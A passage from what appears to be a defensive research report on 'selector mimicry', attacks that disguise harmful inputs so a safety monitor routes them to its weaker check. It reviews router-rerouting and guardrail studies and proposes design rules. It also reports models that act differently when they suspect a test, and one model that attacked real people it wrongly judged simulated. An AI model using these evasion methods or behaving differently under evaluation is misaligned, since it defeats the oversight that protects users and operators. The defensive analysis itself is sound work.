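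The example assumes that the attacker requires more than a 15% chance of success. An attacker who would accept a 10% chance goes ahead even after being flagged, and his overall chance of success stays at 41%. The example also assumes that he acts alone. If a group has two members and the profile judges them independently, there is a 64% chance that the profile misses at least one of them, and a group that tests both before choosing succeeds 51% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett say that probing can also backfire on groups, and object that critics assume an endless supply of unconnected members. Intelligence services may know that two people belong to the same group.

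Deterrence can also multiply the value of a small improvement in detection. Martonosi and Barnett assumed that *T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%. At their guessed *Q* of 0.35, a terrorist group attacks with probability 0.8 and then succeeds with probability 0.65, so the chance of a successful attack is 52%. Raising *Q* by five points, to 0.40, lowers those probabilities to 0.7 and 0.6, and the chance of a successful attack falls by ten points, to 42%. But Martonosi and Barnett had no data on *T*, which may be close to zero for someone typing prompts into a chat service.

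### How strongly to follow suspicion

In 2009, the computer scientist William Press found a weakness in profiling that doesn't require the attacker to learn anything. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, assumes that exactly one person in a population of *N* is dangerous, and that the authorities know the probability *π<sub>i</sub>* that it is person *i*. Each search picks someone at random, choosing person *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, and the same person can come up again. If person *i* is the dangerous one, it takes 1/*q<sub>i</sub>* searches on average to reach them. The expected number of searches is therefore

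$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i}{q_i}$$

If everyone is equally likely to be searched, each *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1/*N* and the sum is *N*. If the authorities search people in proportion to suspicion, *q<sub>i</sub>* equals *π<sub>i</sub>*, every term is 1, and the sum is again *N*. Their knowledge gains them nothing over searching everyone equally, because they keep searching the same suspicious but innocent people. The sum is smallest when *q<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the square root of *π<sub>i</sub>*. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should then get three times as many screenings.

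In this example, ten of 100 people are each nine times as suspicious as any of the other 90. The last column of the table is for the case where the dangerous person has managed to look like one of the 90.

| Searches divided | Average number needed | Number needed if the dangerous person looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| equally | 100 | 100 |
| in proportion to suspicion | 100 | 180 |
| by the square root of suspicion | 80 | 120 |

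The square-root rule is the best of the three when the probabilities are right, and it loses much less than proportional searching when someone has manipulated them. Press's proof covers only the first case, since it assumes the probabilities are fixed and accurate.

The result applies only where the same person can be searched more than once. If the authorities could search each person once, from the most suspicious to the least, they would need about 30 searches in this example. A monitor that reads each message once and records the result does not waste effort in the way Press describes. A company that repeatedly samples activity from the same accounts or agents might, and the square root is then a reasonable guide to how strongly it should favour the suspicious ones.

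### Three adversaries of an AI monitor

A passenger can find out whether the profile flags them but can't easily change the records it uses. Attackers of an AI monitor differ from passengers, and from one another, in what they know, what feedback they get and how often they can try.

| Adversary | Knowledge | Feedback | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | published descriptions of the safeguards | an answer or a refusal | many, until the service closes the account |
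| Author of text injected into an agent's inputs | often neither the user's task nor the monitor | often none | one text may reach many agents |
| The monitored model | the task and what ordinary work looks like | blocked actions during a session | many sessions, but one discovery can expose every copy |

**An outside user** usually learns less than an airport passenger about which checks were used. An answer looks the same regardless, so a harmless test message reveals little. A refusal may come from the weak check, the strong check or the model itself. But the user finds out at once whether a harmful message got through, and a failed attempt has much milder consequences than an arrest at an airport. The user can also reword the message, whereas a terrorist group has to find another member.

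Repeated attempts can get past even a good defense. If each attempt had an independent 78% chance of detection, at least one of ten would get through 92% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, since a check that catches one wording will often catch the next. If the service closes an account at the first flag, each account gives the attacker a 22% chance of success, and the number of accounts they have matters more than the number of wordings they can try.

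Tests by experts give some idea of the effort a bypass takes. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. These figures describe whole systems and skilled attackers, so they can't be split into *C*, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>.

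For this adversary, the main unknown is *C* on disguised inputs. OpenAI's figure of 96% for its topic classifier is an estimate of *C* for biology content in general, including content nobody tried to disguise. The detection rates of both checks on disguised inputs are also unknown, as are the number of tries and the threshold *T*. The company knows *r* because it sets that rate.

**An attacker who injects text** never talks to the monitored system, but puts instructions in a web page, an email or a file and waits for someone's agent to read them. Martonosi and Barnett discuss the airport equivalent, in which a passenger carries a dangerous item without knowing it. Profiling assesses the passenger, who really is harmless. Similarly, a selector that judges a session by the user's request or history may assign it weaker checks because the user is asking for something ordinary. *C* could then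 be low even though the attacker has not tried to imitate anything. A selector that reads the web page or the agent's next action has a better chance of catching the attack.

This attacker has to guess the rest of the input. The same injected text might appear during a hotel booking or a software repair, and what looks routine in one would stand out in the other. The attacker gets feedback only if the agent does something visible from outside, such as sending a message. Without feedback, a thousand agents reading the page give the attacker a thousand tries with the same disguise, but no way to improve it between tries. But an attacker who can buy access to the same agent product can practise on their own copy and get the same feedback as an outside user.

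Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed at least as well as its predecessor on every prompt-injection evaluation in the report. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The results therefore measure how often the model itself resists, but they do not measure *C* or either of the monitor's detection rates. It is also unknown how many agents a given text reaches and how well the attacker can guess their tasks. *T* is probably low, since leaving a text on a web page costs almost nothing.

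**The monitored model** writes the actions that the monitor reads. It has seen enough ordinary work to know what routine commands look like without outside help. It may not know that there are different routes, or what the selector treats as easy. Within a session it learns when something blocks an action, but it carries that knowledge into the next session only if it has memory or if training reinforces what worked. Martonosi and Barnett's point about connected members applies especially here because copies of a model share the same weights. If the monitor catches an attempt in one session, that is a reason to review all the other sessions.

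### Models that suspect a test

A company needs to estimate its monitor's detection rate before its own model attacks, so it stages situations in which the model might misbehave. The estimate is valid only if the model acts in the test as it would in real use, and models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In one pre-deployment test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.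 Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well only when tested would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

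A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

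If the effect is real, it makes a monitor harder to evaluate because the model makes fewer attempts during testing. Suppose a company runs 100 tests and the monitor catches every attempt. If the model made 34 attempts, the company can be 95% confident that the detection rate is above about 92%, but if it made only seven, that bound falls to 65%. The attempts the model did not make may also be the ones the monitor would have been least likely to catch.

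Anthropic's audits suggest that test awareness often affects what a model does, but they don't show in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a score from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judging model linked Mythos 5.2's internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

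A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that suspects a test may avoid causing harm if it expects a hidden examiner, but it may see no reason to hold back if it thinks its victims are simulated.

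In Martonosi and Barnett's terms, a model's suspicion that it is being tested bears mainly on *T*, whether it makes an attempt at all. This suspicion has little bearing on *C*, because a model can believe that someone is watching without knowing which actions the selector would send to the strong check. Nobody has published a value of *C* for a model that deliberately makes its actions look routine. The two checks' detection rates on such actions are equally uncertain, as is how often a model would make an attempt outside a test.

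## What experiments on routers and staged guardrails have found

Two lines of research come close to measuring *C* under attack. One studies routers that choose which language model answers a question, and includes attacks on the router itself. The other studies staged guardrails, which do choose between checks, but tests them only with existing jailbreaks that were not adapted to the system.

### Moving harmful prompts to a weaker model

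The experiment closest to selector mimicry is the safety-bypass test by Zhang and colleagues. They put 50 harmful questions to the system in five forms each, once plainly and four times with a published jailbreak method. A router sent each of the 250 prompts to either a strong model, GPT-4o, or a weak one, Mixtral-8x7B. Without a router, the weak model gave a harmful answer to 76.0% of the prompts and the strong model to 10.4%, so the model's own refusal serves as a check here.

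Zhang and colleagues tested four routers, all of which estimate how likely the strong model is to give the better answer. Three learn to do this in training: BERT, a small language model; Llama-3-8B, a larger one; and matrix factorization, a method that scores each pairing of a model and a query. The researchers set each router's threshold so that half of the prompts went to the strong model and half to the weak one, then added text to the prompts to make the router choose the weak model.

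The fourth router most closely resembles a look-up selector. It compares each new query with stored queries for which people have voted on the two models' answers, and weights those votes by how similar each stored query is to the new one.

These are the results when the attacker could see the router's scores:

| Router | Prompts sent to the weak model | Share of the strong model's prompts that moved | Harmful answers |
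|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 50.0% → 96.2% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity to past queries | 50.4% → 72.6% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| BERT | 50.0% → 61.4% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.0% → 47.8% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

The airport formula predicts these losses well. The weak model withheld a harmful answer 24.0% of the time and the strong model 89.6%, a difference of 65.6 points. With matrix factorization, the share of prompts reaching the strong model fell by 46.2 points, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.462 × 65.6, or 30.3 points, close to the measured loss of 30.6. Nearly all of the loss came from prompts going to the weak model instead of the strong one, and the added text did little to make either model more compliant.

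The added text lowered the similarity router's estimate for the strong model by only 1.4 percentage points on average, yet 45% of the strong model's prompts crossed the threshold. A router that averages over many past queries gives most new ones nearly the same score, so a very small change in score can change the route. A selector that looks at only seven neighbours would behave differently, so the 45% figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

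An attacker who couldn't see the scores did worse against most of the routers. The attack rerouted 62.6% of the strong model's prompts under matrix factorization, 35.8% under Llama-3-8B, 13.5% under BERT and 10.2% under the similarity router. The added text was readable and shared features with queries that routers already send to the target model. If it did share those features, text aimed at the weak model would have looked like an easy query, making this the closest example of imitating easy inputs in these experiments. However, Zhang and colleagues prepared the text using the same four routers, so an attacker who knew nothing about the routers might do even worse.

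How easily a prompt could be rerouted also depended on its form. Plain questions and short, readable jailbreaks were the easiest to reroute. Jailbreaks that wrap the request in layers of fiction were the hardest, and almost none of them were rerouted with the BERT or similarity router. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long templates and unreadable strings in other jailbreaks weaken the effect of the added text. An attacker may have trouble misdirecting the router and jailbreaking the model with the same prompt, because the jailbreak text also changes the router's input.

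There is some evidence of this attack outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that attackers got the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 to send harmful queries to a cheaper, less secure model by adding a short phrase to them.

The experiment tests the relevant attacker and direction of attack, and it found an increase in harm, but its router chooses between models, not checks. A router trained on which answers people prefer isn't trained to treat harmful prompts as hard ones, whereas a selector trained on detection errors might learn to do so. The routers and models also date from 2023 and 2024. If newer small models refuse more often, moving a prompt to one of them helps the attacker less.

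### Confidently wrong first verdicts

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built GuardChain, a three-stage jailbreak guardrail that chooses which checks to run on each prompt. First, a list of text patterns blocks the most obvious attacks. LightGBM, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, then scores the remaining prompts by the words and word fragments they contain. Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a graphics processor, reads only the prompts that LightGBM can't settle.

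LightGBM's score *s* runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and the default rule is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } s > 0.65 \\ \text{allow} & \text{if } s < 0.35 \\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A prompt with a score of 0.4 goes to Mamba. One with a score of 0.1 passes without Mamba reading it.

Majhi and colleagues collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious, and tested the system under three conditions. In the ordinary test, all nine sources appeared in both training and testing. In the new-source test, they trained LightGBM on four sources and tested it on attacks from the other five. In the obfuscated test, they disguised the wording with random character changes.

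The new-source test contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts:

| Checks | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and LightGBM | 2,307 | 72% |
| GuardChain, with Mamba for uncertain cases | 1,910 | 60% |
| Mamba on every prompt | about 80 | 2.5% |

Majhi and colleagues call the cause confident miscalibration. A well-calibrated classifier's scores match how often prompts are harmful, so about one in five of the prompts it scores at 0.2 is harmful. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training data, so an attack in unfamiliar words shows few signs of harm and scores near 0. A score near 0.5 would reflect how little evidence LightGBM has. Escalating uncertain cases doesn't help with these attacks because LightGBM gives them confident scores.

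The paper's counts imply that at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, bypassed Mamba. Its headline figure is that 72% got a confident benign verdict and bypassed Mamba, but that figure includes all 2,307 attacks that the first two stages missed, and Mamba caught 397 of those after escalation.

That is still a very large loss, and most of it comes from the selection. Mamba alone missed about 80 attacks, so it would have caught at least 1,830 of the 1,910 that got through. The saving was modest by comparison. Majhi and colleagues estimate that GuardChain costs $3.58 per million prompts on this test, compared with $6.80 for running Mamba on every prompt.

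Mamba's 2.5% needs two qualifications. Mamba flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, while GuardChain flagged seven. Mamba may also have trained on data from the five test sources. When Majhi and colleagues tested another language model, Gemma-2B, its F1 score was 0.795 when it had trained only on the other four sources and 0.997 when it had trained on all nine. If Mamba had the same advantage, a strong check to which the attacks were also new would have saved fewer of the 1,830.

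These attacks came from other collections and were not designed to fool LightGBM. They looked easy because they resembled no known attack, whereas a harmful input in a selector mimicry attack looks easy because it resembles harmless traffic. Majhi and colleagues propose escalating more often when a prompt contains many unfamiliar fragments, which should catch new kinds of attack but would do little against one written in the most ordinary words.

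Another remedy is to escalate more cases. When LightGBM escalated only prompts scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, GuardChain's F1 on new sources was 0.478. Widening the band to its default of 0.35 to 0.65 raised F1 to 0.573 and sent 20.3% of prompts to Mamba. The 1,910 attacks that still got through include some that scored below the wider band, and sending those to Mamba would mean escalating a growing share of all traffic.

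### A learned router against a fixed rule

Majhi and colleagues also replaced the fixed rule with a trained router. The router uses LightGBM's score and five simple features of the text, such as its length and how often it repeats words, to predict whether to escalate. On ordinary prompts, it did slightly better than a fixed rule (an F1 of 0.980 against 0.971) and sent only 1.1% of them to Mamba.

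On obfuscated prompts, the router had an F1 of 0.31, lower than the fixed rule (0.39) and even LightGBM alone (0.35). The router had been trained only on clean text, where LightGBM's confident predictions are usually right, and it escalated just 0.4% of the obfuscated prompts.

These numbers don't fit the paper's main results, where LightGBM reaches an F1 of 0.95 on obfuscated prompts. The most likely explanation is that LightGBM was trained on obfuscated prompts for the main results but only on clean ones for the router test. If so, the comparison between the router and the fixed rule is sound, but it applies to a system whose parts were never trained on obfuscated text.

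If that reading is right, a company that compared the trained router with the fixed rule only on ordinary traffic would pick the router, which did better on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. This experiment, too, had no adaptive attacker. The obfuscation was random and damaged the text for every check alike.

Adding stages didn't always help on ordinary traffic either. In the ordinary test, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968, and GuardChain had 0.911. The text patterns classified 18% of the prompts before they reached LightGBM, and evidently got enough of them wrong to cancel any benefit from Mamba, which handled only 1.9%.

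A smaller test used 500 conversations that approach a harmful request over five turns, starting with an academic question and ending with the request itself. In 71% of the conversations, one word-based classifier raised no flag until the final turn. LightGBM flagged every conversation, and the paper reports that it flagged 96% of them by the second turn. Majhi and colleagues say LightGBM succeeded partly because the conversations followed fixed templates. The test is relevant to the harmless-looking steps discussed earlier, but it measured single classifiers, not the choice between them.

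### Harmful requests that already look easy

An attacker needs no disguise if the router already classifies harmful requests as easy. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested whether routers do this in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, using 50 harmful prompts and several sets of harmless ones. They tested three of the four routers that Zhang and colleagues later attacked, and two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service. The table gives the share of each set that the routers sent to the stronger model.

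| Router | Simple code | Simple arithmetic | Writing tasks | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 70% | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 75% | 69% |

These routers are meant to judge a query's difficulty, but the open-source ones sent almost all the simple code and arithmetic to the strong model, although the weak one could answer just as well. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers respond to a query's category, not its complexity. When they added words from mathematics or programming to queries about other subjects, 98% of the routing decisions changed. The added words pushed queries towards the strong model, the reverse of selector mimicry, but the result shows how much a router can depend on surface features.

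In the harmful-prompt test, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request it received, while the strong model, GPT-4o, complied with none of the plain ones. The system could have refused every plain harmful request by sending them all to GPT-4o, but the matrix factorization router sent about 96% of them to Mistral-7B, which answered them.

Two jailbreak methods slightly increased the share of prompts that reached GPT-4o. The share was 2% for plain requests (one prompt fewer than in the table), 6% for requests reworded to be persuasive and 16% for requests followed by a string of nonsense. The jailbreaks targeted the answering model, and their side effect on the router worked against the attacker. But this made little difference, since at least 84% of the prompts still went to a model that always complied.

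Zhang and colleagues' data support the finding for two of the routers. They split each set of prompts evenly by using its median score as the threshold. Under matrix factorization, the median was 0.10 for harmful prompts, 0.16 for open-ended questions, 0.24 for multiple-choice questions and 0.26 for school mathematics. A real service has to use one threshold for all its traffic, and one that divided ordinary questions evenly would send most of the harmful prompts to the weak model even without an attack. BERT's scores had the same pattern. The safety-bypass experiment therefore started from a higher *C* than these two routers would probably have in use, so the attack had more detection to remove.

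The reason for the low scores is uncertain. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the router's training data, and they suggest a possible backdoor, a weakness that someone has planted in the data. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they wrote that the training examples resembling harmful prompts mostly carried labels favouring the strong model. Those labels ought to have led the router to send such prompts to the strong model, and the published version omits this finding.

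A more ordinary explanation is possible, though they did not test it. The training labels record which of two answers people preferred. People may prefer a model that answers a harmful request to one that refuses, and a router trained on those labels would then learn to send such requests to the model that complies.

The smaller differences between routers mean little because the test used only 50 harmful prompts. The Bedrock router for Meta's models was an exception, since it sent most of the harmful prompts to the larger model. The other routers' results show that a selector can have a low *C* for harmful inputs even without an attacker, if its designers trained it for something other than catching harm.

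### Pushing queries towards the strong model

The earliest of these attacks on routers steered queries to the more expensive model rather than the cheaper one. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025), the attacker does this by adding a short text to the query. The attacker might want better answers than they have paid for or to run up a company's bill, both of which are forms of the cost escalation described earlier.

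When the attacker knew the router, adding the same text to every query sent the strong model between 73% and 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, depending on the router and the type of question. Asking the router to treat a query as complex did not work well.

Knowing the exact router helped the attack but was not essential. Text prepared against one router moved between 16% and 82% of multiple-choice questions to the strong model under another. Among commercial services, the same texts moved 79% to 91% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model at Unify, and 15% to 21% at NotDiamond, which already sent most queries to the strong model. At OpenRouter, some texts moved every query and others moved none.

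The quality of the answers did not fall. On school mathematics, the system's accuracy rose from between 44% and 50% to between 63% and 67%, because the better model now answered nearly every question. Language models still answer well when a prompt contains a little irrelevant text, but that text changed the routers' choices. This supports the premise that an attacker can change how an input looks to a selector while keeping the input's effect, at least for short questions.

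Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in both directions, so the results can be compared directly. In each test, the attacker could see the router's scores. The figures give the share of queries that moved to the model the attacker chose.

| Router | Arithmetic, to the strong model | Arithmetic, to the weak model | Harmful prompts, to the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 99% | 95% | 92% |
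| Similarity to past queries | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| BERT | 99% | 74% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 10% | 9% |

A high success rate at pushing queries to a router's strong model is a poor predictor of success at imitating easy queries to reach the weak one. For the Llama-3-8B router, the rate falls from 86% towards the strong model to 9% towards the weak model. On two other sets of questions, the attack on this router backfired, reducing the share of queries sent to the weak model from 50% to 33% on one set and 43% on the other.

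Zhang and colleagues examined the Llama-3-8B router's internal representations. They found that easy queries with the added text had moved away from other easy queries and closer to difficult ones, which means the altered queries mimicked hard inputs.

Shafran and colleagues point out that a system might classify malicious content by combining models that each specialise in one kind of harm, and that steering an input away from the right specialist could help it evade detection. RouteGuard, the system of five experts described earlier, has this structure. Shafran and colleagues left testing this attack to future work.

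A selector can also be part of a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model, an internal router sends each token to a few of many specialised components. Shafran and colleagues cite two attacks on such models, a denial-of-service attack by Hayes and colleagues and one by Yona and colleagues that reveals other users' prompts. Neither attack aims to get harmful content past a classifier, so neither shows how well imitating easy inputs weakens the checks a defense selects.

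### Defenses that look for the added text

The text in the most effective attacks was gibberish, so a defense could try to filter it by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is high for nonsense. For the similarity router, Shafran and colleagues found a perplexity threshold that caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

They then prepared new text with a perplexity close to that of normal queries. The same threshold detected none of it, and the attack still worked, though less often. On school mathematics, the share of queries that moved fell from 98% to 70% for the similarity router, from 100% to 98% for matrix factorization, from 100% to 88% for BERT and from 94% to 81% for Llama-3-8B.

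Zhang and colleagues built a stronger detector, RerouteGuard, which is unrelated to RouteGuard. It pairs each new query with four normal ones from its training data and judges whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind. It blocks the new query if more than two of the four pairs look mismatched. The check takes about nine milliseconds.

The table compares defenses on easy questions that an attacker pushed towards the strong model. Each figure is an average over the three ways of preparing the text.

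| Router | No defense | Perplexity filter | Vote of four routers | RerouteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 93% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Similarity to past queries | 98% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| BERT | 100% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 43% | 100% | 0% |

A perplexity filter stopped most of the gibberish attack text but none of the readable attack text. Having four routers vote did not help, because text that worked on one usually worked on the others. Adding similar selectors would therefore do little to protect a selector.

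RerouteGuard earned its perfect score on texts produced by the same three methods that supplied its training examples. An attacker who took the detector into account and had full knowledge of the router rerouted 26% to 32% of the queries. An attacker who could see only the scores still failed every time. RerouteGuard was 96% accurate on difficult but legitimate queries.

These tests appear to cover only attacks that raise costs. Zhang and colleagues trained RerouteGuard on easy, harmless questions, with and without the added text, because those are the queries that someone inflating costs would alter. They did not report how it performs on harmful prompts that an attacker has pushed towards the weak model, so there is no figure to compare with the rise from 45.2% to 58.9% in the similarity router's harmful answers.

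The detectors also depend on the added text being recognisable. An attacker using selector mimicry can reword the whole request instead of adding a separate block, and a filter for unnatural language has little to detect in a message that reads like ordinary traffic.

Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. This works only against attacks that push queries to the strong model. In selector mimicry, the attacker's inputs get the weak check, as do nearly everyone else's, so the account looks normal.

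### What each study tested

Zhang and colleagues attacked a system that selects models, while Majhi and colleagues tested one that selects checks, but without an attacker. The table shows which part of the problem each of the four studies covers.

| Study | What the selector chooses | Natural shift | Attack on the base checks or models | Attack on the selector | Imitation of easy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
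| Zhang and colleagues | answering model | no | yes, four jailbreak methods | yes, in both directions | partly, with readable added text |
| Majhi and colleagues | check | yes, five new sources | yes, existing jailbreaks and random obfuscation | no | no |
| Kassem and colleagues | answering model | yes, harmful prompts and simple tasks | yes, two jailbreak methods | only added keywords, towards the strong model | no |
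| Shafran and colleagues | answering model | no | no | yes, mainly towards the strong model | no |

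## Design rules that limit the damage

Filters for strange text can fail, so a defender also needs rules that limit the damage when a disguise works. Selector mimicry depends on three conditions: the attacker can change how an input looks while keeping it harmful, the weak check misses the harm, and the reference set holds few similar attacks. A design rule can remove one of these conditions or limit the loss when all three hold. Nobody has tested such rules against selector mimicry, so the evidence comes from related systems and from arithmetic.

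### Let the selector only add checks

One rule is to run a baseline check on every input and let the selector add checks but never remove that one. The added checks also can't overrule a flag from the baseline check. An attacker who fools the selector completely still faces the baseline check, so detection can't fall below that check's own rate. RouteGuard breaks the rule because its null route removes every expert. SafeRoute and the combined score in Constitutional Classifiers++ break it because the larger model can overrule a flag from the smaller one.

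In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a similar design rule into a defense that protects AI agents from injected text. ROPE controls which values an agent may use in a consequential action, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than choosing between detectors. Each value has a default rule that the researchers reviewed in advance. A payment's recipient, for example, must appear in the user's request or in content from a source the user named. Before each task, a language model acting as a router reads the request and can override the defaults. Loosening a rule is equivalent to skipping a check, so the researchers added a clamp that discards any override looser than the default.

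They compared four routers on 60 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Without any defense, 49.6% of attacks succeeded.

| Router | Rules loosened | Rules tightened | Attack success without clamp | Attack success with clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67 | 16 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 9 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 13 | 1.6% | 0.0% |

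The routers loosened these rules by mistake, since they never read the text that carried the attacks. An attacker who could influence a router would try to loosen the rules that mattered most, and the clamp would discard those overrides too. But the zeros in the last column depend on the defaults. The default rules also let no attacks through when used without a router, so a policy at least as strict should let none through either.

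The clamp made the agent less useful. With no attack present, the agent using the three cheaper routers completed 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks without the clamp and 15.0% to 18.3% with it. It completed 25.0% with the defaults alone, so a weak router that could only tighten rules was worse than no router. The differences amount to a few tasks, but they make sense because attack success was already zero and extra strictness could only block legitimate work.

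A monitor that follows this rule gives up some savings in computation. Suppose a small filter uses 1 unit of computation per input, a mid-sized model 5 and a large model 25. An unrestricted selector sends 80% of inputs to the filter alone, 15% to the mid-sized model alone and 5% to the large model alone, for an average of 2.8 units. If every input must also go through the filter, the average rises to 3.0. If every input must go through the mid-sized model instead, the average rises to 6.25, a quarter of what running the large model on everything would use. The rule itself therefore adds little computation, and the savings a defender gives up depend mainly on how strong a baseline they choose.

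Some evidence suggests that selection of this kind can still save money. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), a small model answered every school mathematics question first, and a larger one took over when a check found low confidence. This matched the larger model's accuracy at less than half the cost. In a separate test, a trained router that chose a model in advance was no more accurate than random assignment at the same cost. Neither test included an attacker, and answering mathematics questions is very different from monitoring.

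The rule removes none of the three conditions, and it limits the loss only for harms that the baseline covers. Across all their tests under the standard attack, Ma and colleagues found 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE without the clamp. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user. In another 21, it was in the text of a message to a recipient the user had chosen, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. ROPE had no rule restricting either kind of text, so the clamp would not have helped in those cases.

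### Strengthen the baseline check

When an attack fools the selector by imitating an easy input, nearly all the remaining detection comes from the check that every input receives. That is why improving this check helped most in the earlier example of an agent monitor.

Training can greatly improve defenses against a known type of attack. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that a guard model cleared 75.0% of attacked inputs before training and about 1% to 2% afterwards. The test attacks came from families left out of training, so the improvement extended beyond the training examples.

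The training slightly increased the guard's false alarms, from 0.2% to 0.7% of harmless texts with the same structure as the attacks. On a set of harmless structured texts, a separate detector for these attacks flagged 54.8%, compared with about 5% for the trained guard. Retraining the baseline check may therefore work better than putting another detector in front of it. Retraining also avoids the extra computation that a larger baseline model would add to every input.

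The attack works only if the weak check misses the harm that remains in the disguised input, and a stronger baseline check makes that less likely. But these results cover one type of attack, and an attacker can look for a disguise that the training did not include.

### Escalate a random share of easy inputs

A selector can also send a random share *r* of the inputs it judges easy to the strong check. The draw doesn't depend on what the input contains, so no disguise changes the odds. Suppose *r* is 0.02 and the strong check catches 90% of attacks. If an attack has fooled both the selector and the weak check, the chance that random escalation catches it is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. Over 50 separate attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

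$$1-(1-0.018)^{50} \approx 0.60$$

Reaching 95% takes 165 attempts. The calculation assumes the strong check's misses are independent. If all 50 attempts use the same disguise, and there is a 10% chance that this disguise always fools the strong check, the figure falls to 57%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 90%.

Random escalation works much better against an attacker who has to try repeatedly than against one who needs a single success. An agent that leaks a little data in each session may eventually be caught, but one that deletes a company's backups in a single action has a 98.2% chance of not being caught by random escalation. Of 50 attempts, about 49 get through on average. The company benefits only if it responds to the one it catches, for example by closing the account or reviewing the agent's other sessions.

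In the cost example, randomly escalating 2% of the inputs that would otherwise get only the filter adds 0.4 units, raising the average from 3.0 to 3.4. One benefit is better data. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a router's past choices become its training data, so the data contains fewer and fewer examples of the inputs the router has misjudged. None of the systems they reviewed addresses this problem. Random escalation would help break the loop because neither the selector nor the weak check influences which easy inputs are escalated.

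Over time, this relaxes the requirement that the reference set contain no disguised attacks, but slowly. If a service handles a million easy inputs a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a 2% sample contains 20,000 inputs, about two of them harmful. A new disguise could be in use for weeks before the sample included several examples of it.

### Judge possible harm separately from difficulty

An input can be easy to classify and still be dangerous to get wrong. A selector that chooses checks by difficulty alone assigns the weak check to both a request to rename a file and a request to transfer a million dollars if it predicts that the weak check will judge both correctly.

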